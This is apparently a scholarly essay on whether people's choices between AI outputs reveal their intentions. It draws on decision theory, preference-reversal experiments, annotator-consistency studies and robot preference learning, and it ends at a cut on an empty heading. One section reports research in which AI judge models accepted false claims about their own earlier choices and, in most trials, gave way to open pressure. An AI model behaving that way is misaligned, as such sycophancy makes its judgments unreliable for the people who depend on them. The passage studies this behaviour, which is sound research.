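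When the set of options gives the chooser information, the order of the choices matters. Baccelli discusses Sen's example of someone who accepts an invitation to tea from a vague acquaintance, but declines if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. If the offer that includes cocaine comes first, the person will probably refuse the later invitation to tea too, and the inconsistency never appears. Judges of reports can also learn from the options. If output C has a section on risks, a judge who reads it may realise that the board will ask about them, and may think less of B from then on. An observer who ignores the order will think the judge's taste is inconsistent, when the judge has learned something new.

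Economists can make all these people consistent by describing the options more finely, so that "the only apple" and "one of two apples" count as different options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general way to do this, but agree with Sen that economists still need to know the person's motives. Those motives determine which differences belong in the description. If someone includes every difference, no option appears in two different sets, so any behaviour counts as consistent.

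### Reasons as properties

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, respond by including the motives in the theory. On their account, people see an option as a bundle of properties and care about only some of them. A shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low-fat and fruit-flavoured, but not whether its label has an odd number of letters.

A context, K, is a set of available options together with anything else about the situation that might matter. Some properties depend only on the option, such as being a medium-sized slice. Others depend only on the context, such as there being chocolate on the table. Relational properties depend on both, such as being the largest slice on offer. The properties a person cares about in a context are the motivationally salient ones, written M(K). If P(x,K) is the set of all the properties that option x has in context K, then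 the person sees x as

x_K = P(x,K) ∩ M(K)

which is the set of properties that x has and the person cares about. The fundamental preference relation ranks these bundles, and the ranking stays the same in every context. The person chooses an option whose bundle ranks highest. Dietrich and List call M and the ranking together a reasons structure.

They give the example of a guest who won't take the last fruit of its kind, and the same reasoning applies to the guest with the cake. This guest cares about a slice's size and whether it is the largest on offer. The guest ranks any slice that isn't the largest above one that is, and otherwise prefers bigger slices. Offered a small and a medium slice, the guest takes the small one. The guest switches to the medium slice when a large one is added, because the medium slice is no longer the largest. The same reasons explain both choices, so the guest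 hasn't changed their mind.

Dietrich and List distinguish two ways in which motives can depend on context. The cake guest shows "context-relatedness", because what they care about never changes but includes how a slice compares with the others. In "context-variance", the list of salient properties, M, changes. For example, a guest called William is polite about fruit until he smells chocolate, and then takes the largest piece. Dietrich and List think sophisticated choices often involve context-relatedness and lapses often involve context-variance, though not always. To stop an observer from explaining every awkward choice by a change of motive, they require that M differ between two contexts only if the contexts differ in some recognised property, which in William's case is the chocolate.

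Properties can also be used to predict choices between options that a person has never seen. Suppose a user who is shortening the report for a board cares only whether it includes the costs and whether it is at most three pages long. B has both properties, C has only the first, and A has only the second. If the costs matter more, the user ranks the texts B, C, A. To this user, a two-page version with the costs has the same salient properties as B, so the theory predicts that the user will choose it over A or C. It predicts this even if the user has never seen such a version and so, as Gabriel argued, has revealed no preference about it.

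Dietrich and List describe cautious and bolder ways of making such predictions. A cautious observer predicts a choice only if the new context offers the same bundles of properties as an earlier one, including properties the person ignores. Bolder observers leave out the properties the person ignores, and the boldest also disregard differences between contexts that have never affected what the person cares about. Dietrich and List prove that cautious predictions are correct if some reasons structure explains all the person's choices, observed or not. Bolder predictions are safe only if the particular reasons the observer has inferred also explain the person's choices in new contexts. The boldest predictions also require that no new feature of the context changes what the person cares about.

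The same choices can fit more than one reasons structure. If the costs are all the board needs, every version of the ten-page report either has both of the properties "includes the costs" and "includes what the reader needs in order to decide" or has neither, though this isn't true of a shortened contract. Dietrich and List stress that rival structures attribute different motives to a person and may predict different choices in new contexts. To choose among the structures, they suggest that an observer can prefer properties that make a visible difference to behaviour, or look for evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons. An observer can also prefer structures with few salient properties that seldom change. Keeping the list of properties short can conflict with keeping it fixed, because a short list may have to change often, while one long list can always stay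 fixed but may be psychologically implausible.

So the theory supports the optimist only if someone decides in advance, using more than the choices themselves, which properties a person might care about. If the list includes a separate property for each option in each context, some reasons structure will fit any behaviour. The observer may also find a neat explanation that fails on the next document, if the list omits the property the user cares about.

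### Weighing rival purposes

An observer with a short list of candidate purposes can calculate how much they learn from each comparison. Suppose the user has either the reading slot or the board in mind, and the observer initially considers the two equally likely. The slot is now tighter than in the earlier calculation, so a judge with the slot in mind scores A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0. A judge with the board in mind scores them at 0, 2 and 1, as before. The two judges therefore rank A and B in opposite orders, each with a gap of two points.

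If the judge picks B over A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that choice a probability of 0.88 for the board and 0.12 for the slot. The probability that the judge has the board in mind therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the judge makes a second, independent choice of the same kind, it rises to

0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98

If the judge chooses B over C, by contrast, the observer learns nothing about which of the two purposes the judge has. A judge with either purpose would score B one point above C and choose it with probability 0.73, so the odds don't change.

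The comparisons must be independent. A judge who sees the same two texts again will probably remember the first answer and repeat it, which adds almost no evidence. The second pair should come from a different report and go to a judge with the same purpose, since the calculation fails if it pools judges with different purposes.

A third user wants the shortest report the company's rules allow. One rule requires any paper for the board to include the costs, though this user sees no point in them. While the rule holds, this user ranks the texts B, C, A, as does the user who wants the board to decide well, and we can suppose that their scores are also the same. If the three purposes start out equally likely, two choices of B over A reduce the probability of the reading-slot purpose to about 1% and leave the other two at about 49.5% each. No comparison of these texts will break that tie while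 the rule remains in force.

But suppose the company drops the rule. The user who was only complying now puts A two points above B, while the user who wants the board to decide well still puts B two points above A. A single choice of B raises the probability of the second purpose from about 0.50 to about 0.88. In Dietrich and List's terms, whether the rule is in force is a property of the context, and the compliant user cares about the relation between a text and that context. The test works only if the judge knows that the company has dropped the rule. The result matters to an assistant that also writes for staff, because no rule requires it to include the costs there, and only one of these users might still want them.

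### Choosing which pair to show

A system that can choose its own comparisons should not waste them on pairs like B and C. The usual method is to pick the pair with the highest mutual information, which is the amount by which the system expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty:

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)]

Here w is what is to be learned, in this case the purpose, and q is the judge's answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit when two purposes are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. E is the average over the judge's possible answers, weighted by their probability. The table applies the formula to the original two purposes, the slot and the board, at even odds.

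| Choice | Probability with the slot in mind | Probability with the board in mind | Expected information from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.47 bits |
| C over A | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.41 bits |
| B over C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 bits |

The system should therefore show A and B first. Whichever text the judge picks, the probability of one purpose rises to 0.88, and 0.53 bits of uncertainty remain. The system can then recalculate before choosing the next pair. But the formula only measures information about the listed purposes. If the true purpose isn't listed, the system may choose its pairs efficiently and still settle on a wrong purpose.

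Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply this method to robots. A person first teaches a robot arm by demonstration, for example by guiding it as it carries a mug of coffee across a table. The person may concentrate on keeping the mug away from a laptop and pay little attention to how close it comes to someone nearby. The demonstrations then misrepresent what the person wants, and a robot that relies on them will use its first comparisons to correct the error.

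The robot represents the goal as a set of weights, one for each feature of a movement, such as its distance from the laptop. An earlier method by Merker and colleagues detects which features the person neglected, and a language model is used to pick out features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot uses this to build an "informed prior", a set of probabilities for the weights before it asks the person to compare any movements. For features the person demonstrated well, it keeps the estimate from the demonstrations. For neglected features, it discards that estimate and treats all weights as equally likely. For features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes weights near zero. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the pairs of movements with the highest mutual information are those that differ in these features.

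Merker and colleagues also have the robot explain each question by telling the person which feature it is unsure about and asking them to focus on that feature when comparing the two movements. The robot interprets the answers using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which only the named features count. This assumes that the person ignores the other features, which is wrong if they keep weighing them.

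The simulations used two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a kitchen utensil near a stove. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, and then answered comparisons. Merker and colleagues scored the robot by how well the movements it ranked highest met the true goal. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five comparisons and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The simulated people chose their answers using the same kind of formula as the robot, so these figures show how fast the method learns if the formula is right.

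Explanations had mixed effects in the simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The robot learned a lot about that feature but nothing about how to balance it against the others. An assistant could make the same mistake with the report if it asks the user to compare drafts only on whether they include the costs. It may learn that the user wants the costs included, but not how many extra pages they are worth.

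In the user study, 12 people compared simulated movements of the arm with the coffee cup. Each person answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under all four conditions, which varied whether the robot had the informed prior and whether the comparisons included explanations. Both the informed prior and the explanations helped the robot recover the goal (p < 0.001 for each), and they helped more together than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Participants found comparisons with explanations easier and understood their purpose better. They did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they had no significant preference when ranking the four conditions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features personally.

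These are large effects for such a small study, but the participants didn't choose their own goals. The experimenters told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person, and showed them three good movements first. The study therefore shows that comparisons can recover a goal that people have been given and understand. Every condition also used the correct list of neglected features, whereas a robot that has to work out the list itself will sometimes get it wrong and build the error into its prior. The participants also watched whole movements, so they could see how the robot did the task, whereas someone comparing two finished reports can't see how they were produced.

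One argument for comparisons over further demonstrations is that they take less effort. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected the robot by moving its arm. The average rating of physical effort was much lower for comparisons (3.8) than for corrections (31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

### A counterfactual test of intention

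In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) offer a definition of intention that an observer could try to test. Suppose the outcome were going to happen whatever the person did. If they would then have no reason to prefer the action they took, by this definition they took it in order to bring about that outcome.

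Suppose a person does a, and let O be some outcome of doing so. In the simplest case, the person intends to affect O by doing a if there is an alternative action a′ for which

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O held as it would be under a)

EU is expected utility, the average value of the results to the person, weighted by how likely the person thinks each result is. Before O is held fixed, a must be better than the alternatives. When a person has several aims, the definition holds several outcomes fixed together and includes only the outcomes needed to remove the advantage of a.

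Suppose a user has chosen B over A, and an observer wants to know whether the user intended the board to see the costs. The observer can tell the user that the board already has the costs on a separate sheet, then offer A and B again. If the user preferred B only to get the costs to the board, they now have no reason to accept its two extra pages and will switch to A. A user who simply likes longer text will stay with B.

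A similar comparison can separate an aim from a side effect. Suppose two users choose A, the first because it fits the reading slot and the second because it hides the costs. The observer can't tell their aims apart from that choice alone, so he tells them that the chair will strike out the costs from any version they submit. The first user still prefers A because it is shorter. The second no longer needs A to hide the costs, so has no reason to prefer it.

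Both tests keep the texts the same and change the situation, so a dataset of requests, outputs and choices can contain such a test only if the requests describe the situation. Developers could, for example, give judges the same two reports with different accounts of what the board already has. The judges would have to believe the account they were given, or at least choose as if they did.

The test becomes harder when a person has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the user wants the board to have the costs and also wants to impress a manager with a thorough report, and either reason would be enough to choose B. If the observer guarantees that the board gets the costs, the user still picks B to impress the manager. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the user still intends both outcomes, but the choice changes only if the observer guarantees both. With five possible aims, there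 are 31 combinations to guarantee, though with a good guess about the user's purpose the observer wouldn't need to test most of them.

The definition is also narrower than intention in Bratman's planning sense. It covers what a person wants an action to achieve, but not limits on the means, such as confidentiality. The observer could tell the user how the assistant produced each text and ask them to choose again, but then the user would be judging more than the outcomes.

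### Assumptions that choices cannot test

Like the optimist, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin hope to learn what people want from what they choose, even when people make mistakes. They suggest using further choices to find out what people believe. An experimenter can ask someone to bet on which option they will choose later, and pay a small sum if the bet is right. If the payment is too small to affect the later choice, the bet should reveal what the person expects to do. A developer could use a similar bet to find out whether a judge thinks the board already has the costs, and avoid confusing the judge's beliefs with the judge's purpose.

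Kőszegi and Rabin show that even a bet needs interpretation. Their example is someone who tends to bet on heads after several tails in a row. One theory is that the person commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks heads has become more likely. If, after a run of tails, they prefer a bet that pays blueberries on heads and huckleberries on tails to the reverse, an observer who accepts this theory can conclude that they like blueberries more. Another theory is that the person just likes betting that the coin will land on a different side. In that case, the observer may not be able to conclude anything about which berries they prefer.

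Kőszegi and Rabin argue that every inference from choice to preference, including those of economists who assume that people make no mistakes, depends on some assumption that choices alone cannot test. An experimenter could rule out some explanations by offering the gambler different bets, but interpreting the new choices would again require an assumption about how the gambler's beliefs and desires lead to choices. The same is true of the user who switches to A after hearing that the board has the costs. If the user believed the news and generally chooses what serves their purpose, the switch is strong evidence that they chose B because of the costs. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no further comparison can establish that the user generally chooses what serves their purpose.

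## The view that there is often no settled intention to reveal

Many psychologists doubt that a judge already wants something definite before comparing results. Sceptics and optimists about comparisons both assume that the judge does, and disagree about whether choices can reveal what it is. Slovic opens *The Construction of Preference* with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. People don't have a complete ranking of such options in mind, so they form one when asked.

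A user who types "make this ten-page report shorter" has probably never weighed a one-page version without the costs against a three-page version with them. Shown both, the user has to decide on the spot, and may go by whatever stands out, such as the table of figures or the thought of a manager reading it. An observer who concludes that the user wanted the costs all along is then describing a preference formed seconds ago. More comparisons could not reveal which version the user preferred beforehand, because the user had no preference then.

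### Two ways of asking, two rankings

The best evidence for this comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair was fairly safe and the other was a long shot with a bigger prize, as in this pair:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average value |
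|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone with a fixed ranking should put the bets in the same order both times. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them later asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Few made the opposite reversal. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

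Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether slips could explain the reversals. They assumed that each student had one true preference per pair and sometimes misreported it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. No set of values fitted the data. The nearest fit required both kinds of reversal to be equally common, but students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money, heard their earlier answers and could change them, but 11 still reversed at least some of the time.

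Their explanation is that the two tasks make people process the same information differently. To set a price, people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the risk, but not far enough. When people choose, they have no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences them less.

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student gave steady but conflicting answers about the same two bets. He chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. At the last of those prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet he said he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer with no bet to play, and the experimenter could start again. Someone who had only repeated the comparison would have thought his preference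 was settled.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair of bets, Slovic reports, 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the other bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran an experiment to discredit the finding. They controlled for thirteen possible flaws, including the possibility that the results were affected by the experimenters being psychologists, and the reversals persisted.

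Reversals also occur without gambling. In a study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over a cheaper one. Others saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The researchers think that people who are choosing go by the most important feature, because that is easy to justify, while filling in a figure makes them weigh one feature against another. A user might likewise choose B over A because B includes the costs, which is easy to defend, but say, if asked, that the costs are worth one extra page. B is two pages longer, so that answer favours A.

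These experiments refute the idea that people choose by consulting a ranking they already have. They don't show that the gamblers had no goal, since everybody wanted to win money. The method of asking changed only how they ranked two ways of trying to win it.

### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse made the more radical proposal that many people who answer a question have no opinion on it. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the evidence. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlation between people's answers two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement. Converse did not think people were changing their minds. Real changes of mind should add up over time, but answers four years apart typically agreed as well as answers two years apart. The totals for each side also barely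 moved.

Converse suggested instead that some people held fixed views and everyone else answered at random. This explanation fitted the answers to one question, about power and housing, almost perfectly, and came close on the others. He called the random answers non-attitudes, which people give to oblige the interviewer or to hide their ignorance.

Christopher Achen and other critics blamed the questions, since someone with a stable view can give varying answers to a question that measures it badly. Smith thinks both sides draw the line too sharply, because opinions range from firm to weak or confused to nonexistent. But some people clearly do answer without having an opinion. When interviewers offer "don't know" as an answer, the share of people who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. Judges who compare AI outputs often have no such option. Anthropic's early scale, for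 example, had no midpoint.

### Sorting annotators' responses

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to the data that developers use to train AI models. They distinguish four kinds of annotator response and argue that developers should find out whether responses express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

| Kind of response | What the annotator does | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
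|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | answers without any preference, because the task demands it | wild swings on content that gives no reason for them | leave out or count for less |
| Constructed preference | builds a judgment from whatever stands out | different answers to the same content in other words | improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | misreads the output or misunderstands the task | high scores for obvious failures | fix the task or screen annotators |
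| Genuine preference | expresses a real attitude, which may still be forming | much the same answer over time and across wordings | use for training |

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two outputs, or compare answers to different items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can't detect a consistent misreading. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all four, even if the developers meant something else by the word.

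They tried the first test on PRISM, where people score replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had given the same model's reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

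The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues picked them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, which helps explain why every inconsistent score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude. Someone whose scores are inconsistent may still have a consistent preference between two replies. They might give a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next, yet prefer it to a rude reply on both days.

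For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which annotators in the United States scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The annotators judged the prompts and not the models' replies, so these are not outcome comparisons either. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator rated the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. However, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other.

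Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They also report a shift of about 13 points in mean ratings, but this is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. When they simulated panels of five annotators, 17 verdicts changed with panels from the more consistent half and 11 with panels from the less consistent half.

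The measure of consistency is also open to question. For each annotator, it divides the spread of ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the spread expected for prompts picked at random from everything that annotator rated. It doesn't test whether annotators give the same rating when a prompt is repeated or reworded. Someone who calls every prompt about privacy very harmful will therefore look more consistent than someone who distinguishes an innocent question about school records from an intrusive one, though the second person may have thought harder about privacy. The result does show that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, and that the less consistent ones don't just add random error around the same average. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is an open question whether filtering them out would produce a better reward model.

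### Defending a choice one did not make

If judges had firm preferences, we might expect them to notice when somebody switched their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited online. Each person read 20 requests, each with two AI replies, and picked the better reply. After ten of the choices, they saw a new page with one reply, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

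Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the link between Lucifer and the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Wu sorted all the participants' explanations by which answer they fitted.

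| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says the reply is not the one selected | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the reply the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu concludes that preferences in training data depend heavily on how developers collect them. But the swap came after the choice, so missing it may reflect poor memory or trust in the website. The page showed only one reply, and the participants had no stake in the requests. When people missed the swap and mentioned something specific in their explanation, the explanation fitted their original choice in 69 of 111 cases, so they had evidently retained something about those choices. Wu didn't ask people to make the same comparison again, which would have tested more directly whether their preferences were stable.

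Developers sometimes use AI models as judges instead of people, and Wu tried a similar deception on fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier. After a model had chosen a reply and given its reasons, Wu calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. All fifteen still had their earlier answer in the conversation. When that answer gave the choice without reasons, the rate for one model, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every error. Open pressure had a much larger effect. The typical model gave way in 91% of trials when Wu described its choice correctly but said the other reply was much better.

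Wu also trained reward models on comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies in a small model, while a larger model needed 33% for the same effect. The usual check, how often a reward model predicts the judge's choice, showed little of this damage. In the small model, this accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%. Swaps did far more harm in close comparisons, where a judge is most likely to be making up a preference on the spot, than in clear ones. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 replies was no better than choosing at random.

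Developers could therefore train on many meaningless labels without noticing. But the experiment doesn't show how many real labels are meaningless. The 91% figure is not an estimate of that, because ordinary annotation involves no secret swaps and the dataset contains the reply the judge actually picked.

### Unstable choices and settled purposes

When the judge didn't write the request, an unstable choice doesn't show that the user had no purpose, because the instability may come from the judge's guess about what the user wants. Suppose a hired annotator sees the request to shorten the report and imagines that it is for a reading slot half the time and for a board the other half. With the scores used earlier, the annotator picks B over A with probability 0.27 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, or about 57 times in 100 overall, which looks like almost no preference. But the user may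 know that the report is for the board, and would then pick B 88 times in 100.

Users' choices can also vary when their intention is settled. If two three-page versions both include the costs and differ only in the order of two paragraphs, a user with the board in mind may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Both versions serve the user's purpose, so the variation is not evidence that the user lacks one.

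Instability is stronger evidence of an unsettled intention when users judge replies to their own requests and the replies differ in a way that matters to the purpose. PRISM contains a few such cases, since its participants wrote their own prompts. One person asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings, got advice on planning a cookbook, and scored this reply 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. Perhaps the person wanted a story but found the advice useful too. Or perhaps the request was a whim, and there was little intention to find because almost any friendly reply would do.

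A defender of the usual methods can reply that people don't need fixed preferences for comparisons to be informative. In random-utility models, the value a person puts on an option varies between occasions. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts then has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula represents as a score gap of about 1.1 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, where people weigh legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. But they argue that the model doesn't separate these cases from ones where the person has no preference and the variation reveals nothing, or where the variation follows something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of the replies.

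For example, a judge might always pick A when it appears on the left and pick at random when it appears on the right. If A is on the left half the time, the judge picks it in 75% of comparisons, as someone with a weak but real preference might. Developers can detect this by varying and recording the order, and they can add a term for position to the formula. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer formulas are available, but object that developers still can't learn from them whether to discard a response, reword the question or keep the answer.

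The random-utility reply works well against the objection that people's choices vary, but less well against the gambling experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model that assumed one preference plus random error, and it didn't fit their results. Random variation around a single ranking can't explain why people reliably rank the same bets one way when they choose between them and the opposite way when they price them.

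### Settled ends and open details

Bratman's idea of partial plans allows for something between a complete intention and none. A user can be set on getting the board to decide on Thursday and still be undecided about much of the document. Seeing drafts can then affect the plan in several ways, but the dataset records the same choice of B in each case.

A user who first thinks of the costs when they see B forms a new preference, but their goal stays the same. Anyone who knew that goal and what the board needed could have predicted the choice, so the choice is good evidence of a goal the user already had.

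A different user finds that including the appendix or leaving it out won't affect the board's decision, compares a draft with it to one without, and decides to leave it out. The earlier plan didn't require this. The user completes the intention by comparing the drafts, and then expects later drafts to omit the appendix too. An observer who says the user "wanted it out all along" is wrong, but may correctly predict that the user will want it left out of the next draft.

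Seeing the results can also change the user's purpose. A user who had meant to send the report to the board may see the one-page draft and decide to read it aloud instead. A system that uses this choice of draft to interpret the original request will misread it.

Since intentions in Bratman's sense persist and guide later conduct, an observer can test for one by watching what the user does next. A user who has decided to leave out the appendix will object if it returns in the next draft, while one who merely liked the shorter page may not notice. The test is rough, because people can forget their decisions or have good reason to change them, but it provides evidence that a single comparison cannot.

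The gambling research suggests that people can settle a preference once they see what follows from it. After the experiment with real money, Lichtenstein interviewed 11 of the students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing how an experimenter could drain their points, while two insisted that their original answers were right. According to Slovic, later experimenters got rid of reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. The persuasion and the penalties may have created some of these preferences, but people could see their reasons for holding them.

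Slovic and two colleagues thought that people who design surveys about what a cleaner environment is worth should work more like architects, helping respondents build a defensible answer, than like archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a danger in the same idea when applied to medicine. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps create what they then consent to. He thought doctors therefore have to do this consciously and without dominating the patient.

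An assistant can similarly influence what a user intends by choosing which drafts to show. If it offers only one-page versions, a user who hasn't yet thought about the costs may pick the best of them and settle on a report that leaves them out. The user's later choices may then be consistent even though the board won't get the cost figures it needs.

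## Whether judges choose by their goals or by something else

A user who wants the board to decide can still pick a draft for some other reason, perhaps because it looks thorough or agrees with something the user wrote in the request. So even when users have settled purposes, optimists about comparisons need those purposes to drive the choices, or need to know what else does.

### Predicting a choice and inferring a goal

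Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. It reliably restocks the milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and so keeps only a few small bags in the house. Since the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders large ones, then more of them, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. The pantry's predictions of what its owner will eat are accurate, but they are a poor guide to what the owner wants. The owner has no false beliefs about Doritos, so this failure differs from the one Hausman described.

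Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem, because the data contain only behaviour and someone has to work backwards from it to a mental state. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long a sound takes to come back, but they can turn that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Without that knowledge, collecting more echoes would not help. Developers who want to learn goals from choices likewise need a model of how people get from goals to choices, including how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such a model can't be derived from behaviour alone, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan think that psychologists can supply much of it.

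Fatigue is a simple case. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that learns to predict what radiologists say about X-rays will copy these extra errors along with their expertise. Developers could correct for this if they recorded how long each radiologist had been working, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no medical program that takes fatigue into account.

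They also describe an audit of Facebook, in which the program that ranks posts placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors accounted for how much the content interested the user. When asked, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The program that suggests new friends didn't show the same bias. The proposed explanation is that people scroll through posts automatically but choose friends deliberately, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Someone who accepts this explanation would trust deliberate choices more. A judge who picks between two reports in five seconds probably chooses more automatically, like someone scrolling through posts.

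### What wins comparisons

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets of paired answers to find out what judges reward. They trained a small neural network to describe how the answers in each pair differ, using on average four features from a list of 32. A language model put each feature into words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

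The table gives some of their results and a purpose each feature could serve. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose between two replies from an assistant. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four replies.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate (percentage points) | A purpose it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | Chatbot Arena | +19 | letting a board member find the costs quickly |
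| Refusal | Chatbot Arena | −31 | preventing harm |
| Uncertainty or deflection | HH-RLHF | −14 | warning the board that a figure is a guess |
| Emphasis on sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 | choosing a supplier with low emissions |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 | putting a nervous reader at ease |

Any of these features can be a surface preference for one judge and part of another judge's purpose. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's win rate by 48 points, the largest effect in that dataset, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs. Some of them may just like prose, but a user who has to read the report aloud needs it.

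When Movva and colleagues read the examples for sustainability, they found that it was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked. The annotators apparently chose against it because it didn't serve the purpose of the request. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely reason, since three quarters of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn that sustainability is bad, and mark down an answer to somebody who had asked about it.

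The features predict choices better than chance, by about two thirds as much as a reward model does. In 60% of the pairs checked, the annotator's explanation matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair, compared with 33% for features it had not found there. Explanations are weak evidence, though, since most of Wu's participants failed to notice when they were defending a reply they had rejected. The features also only correlate with choices. For example, judges may reward headings because careful answers tend to have them.

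### Length and brevity

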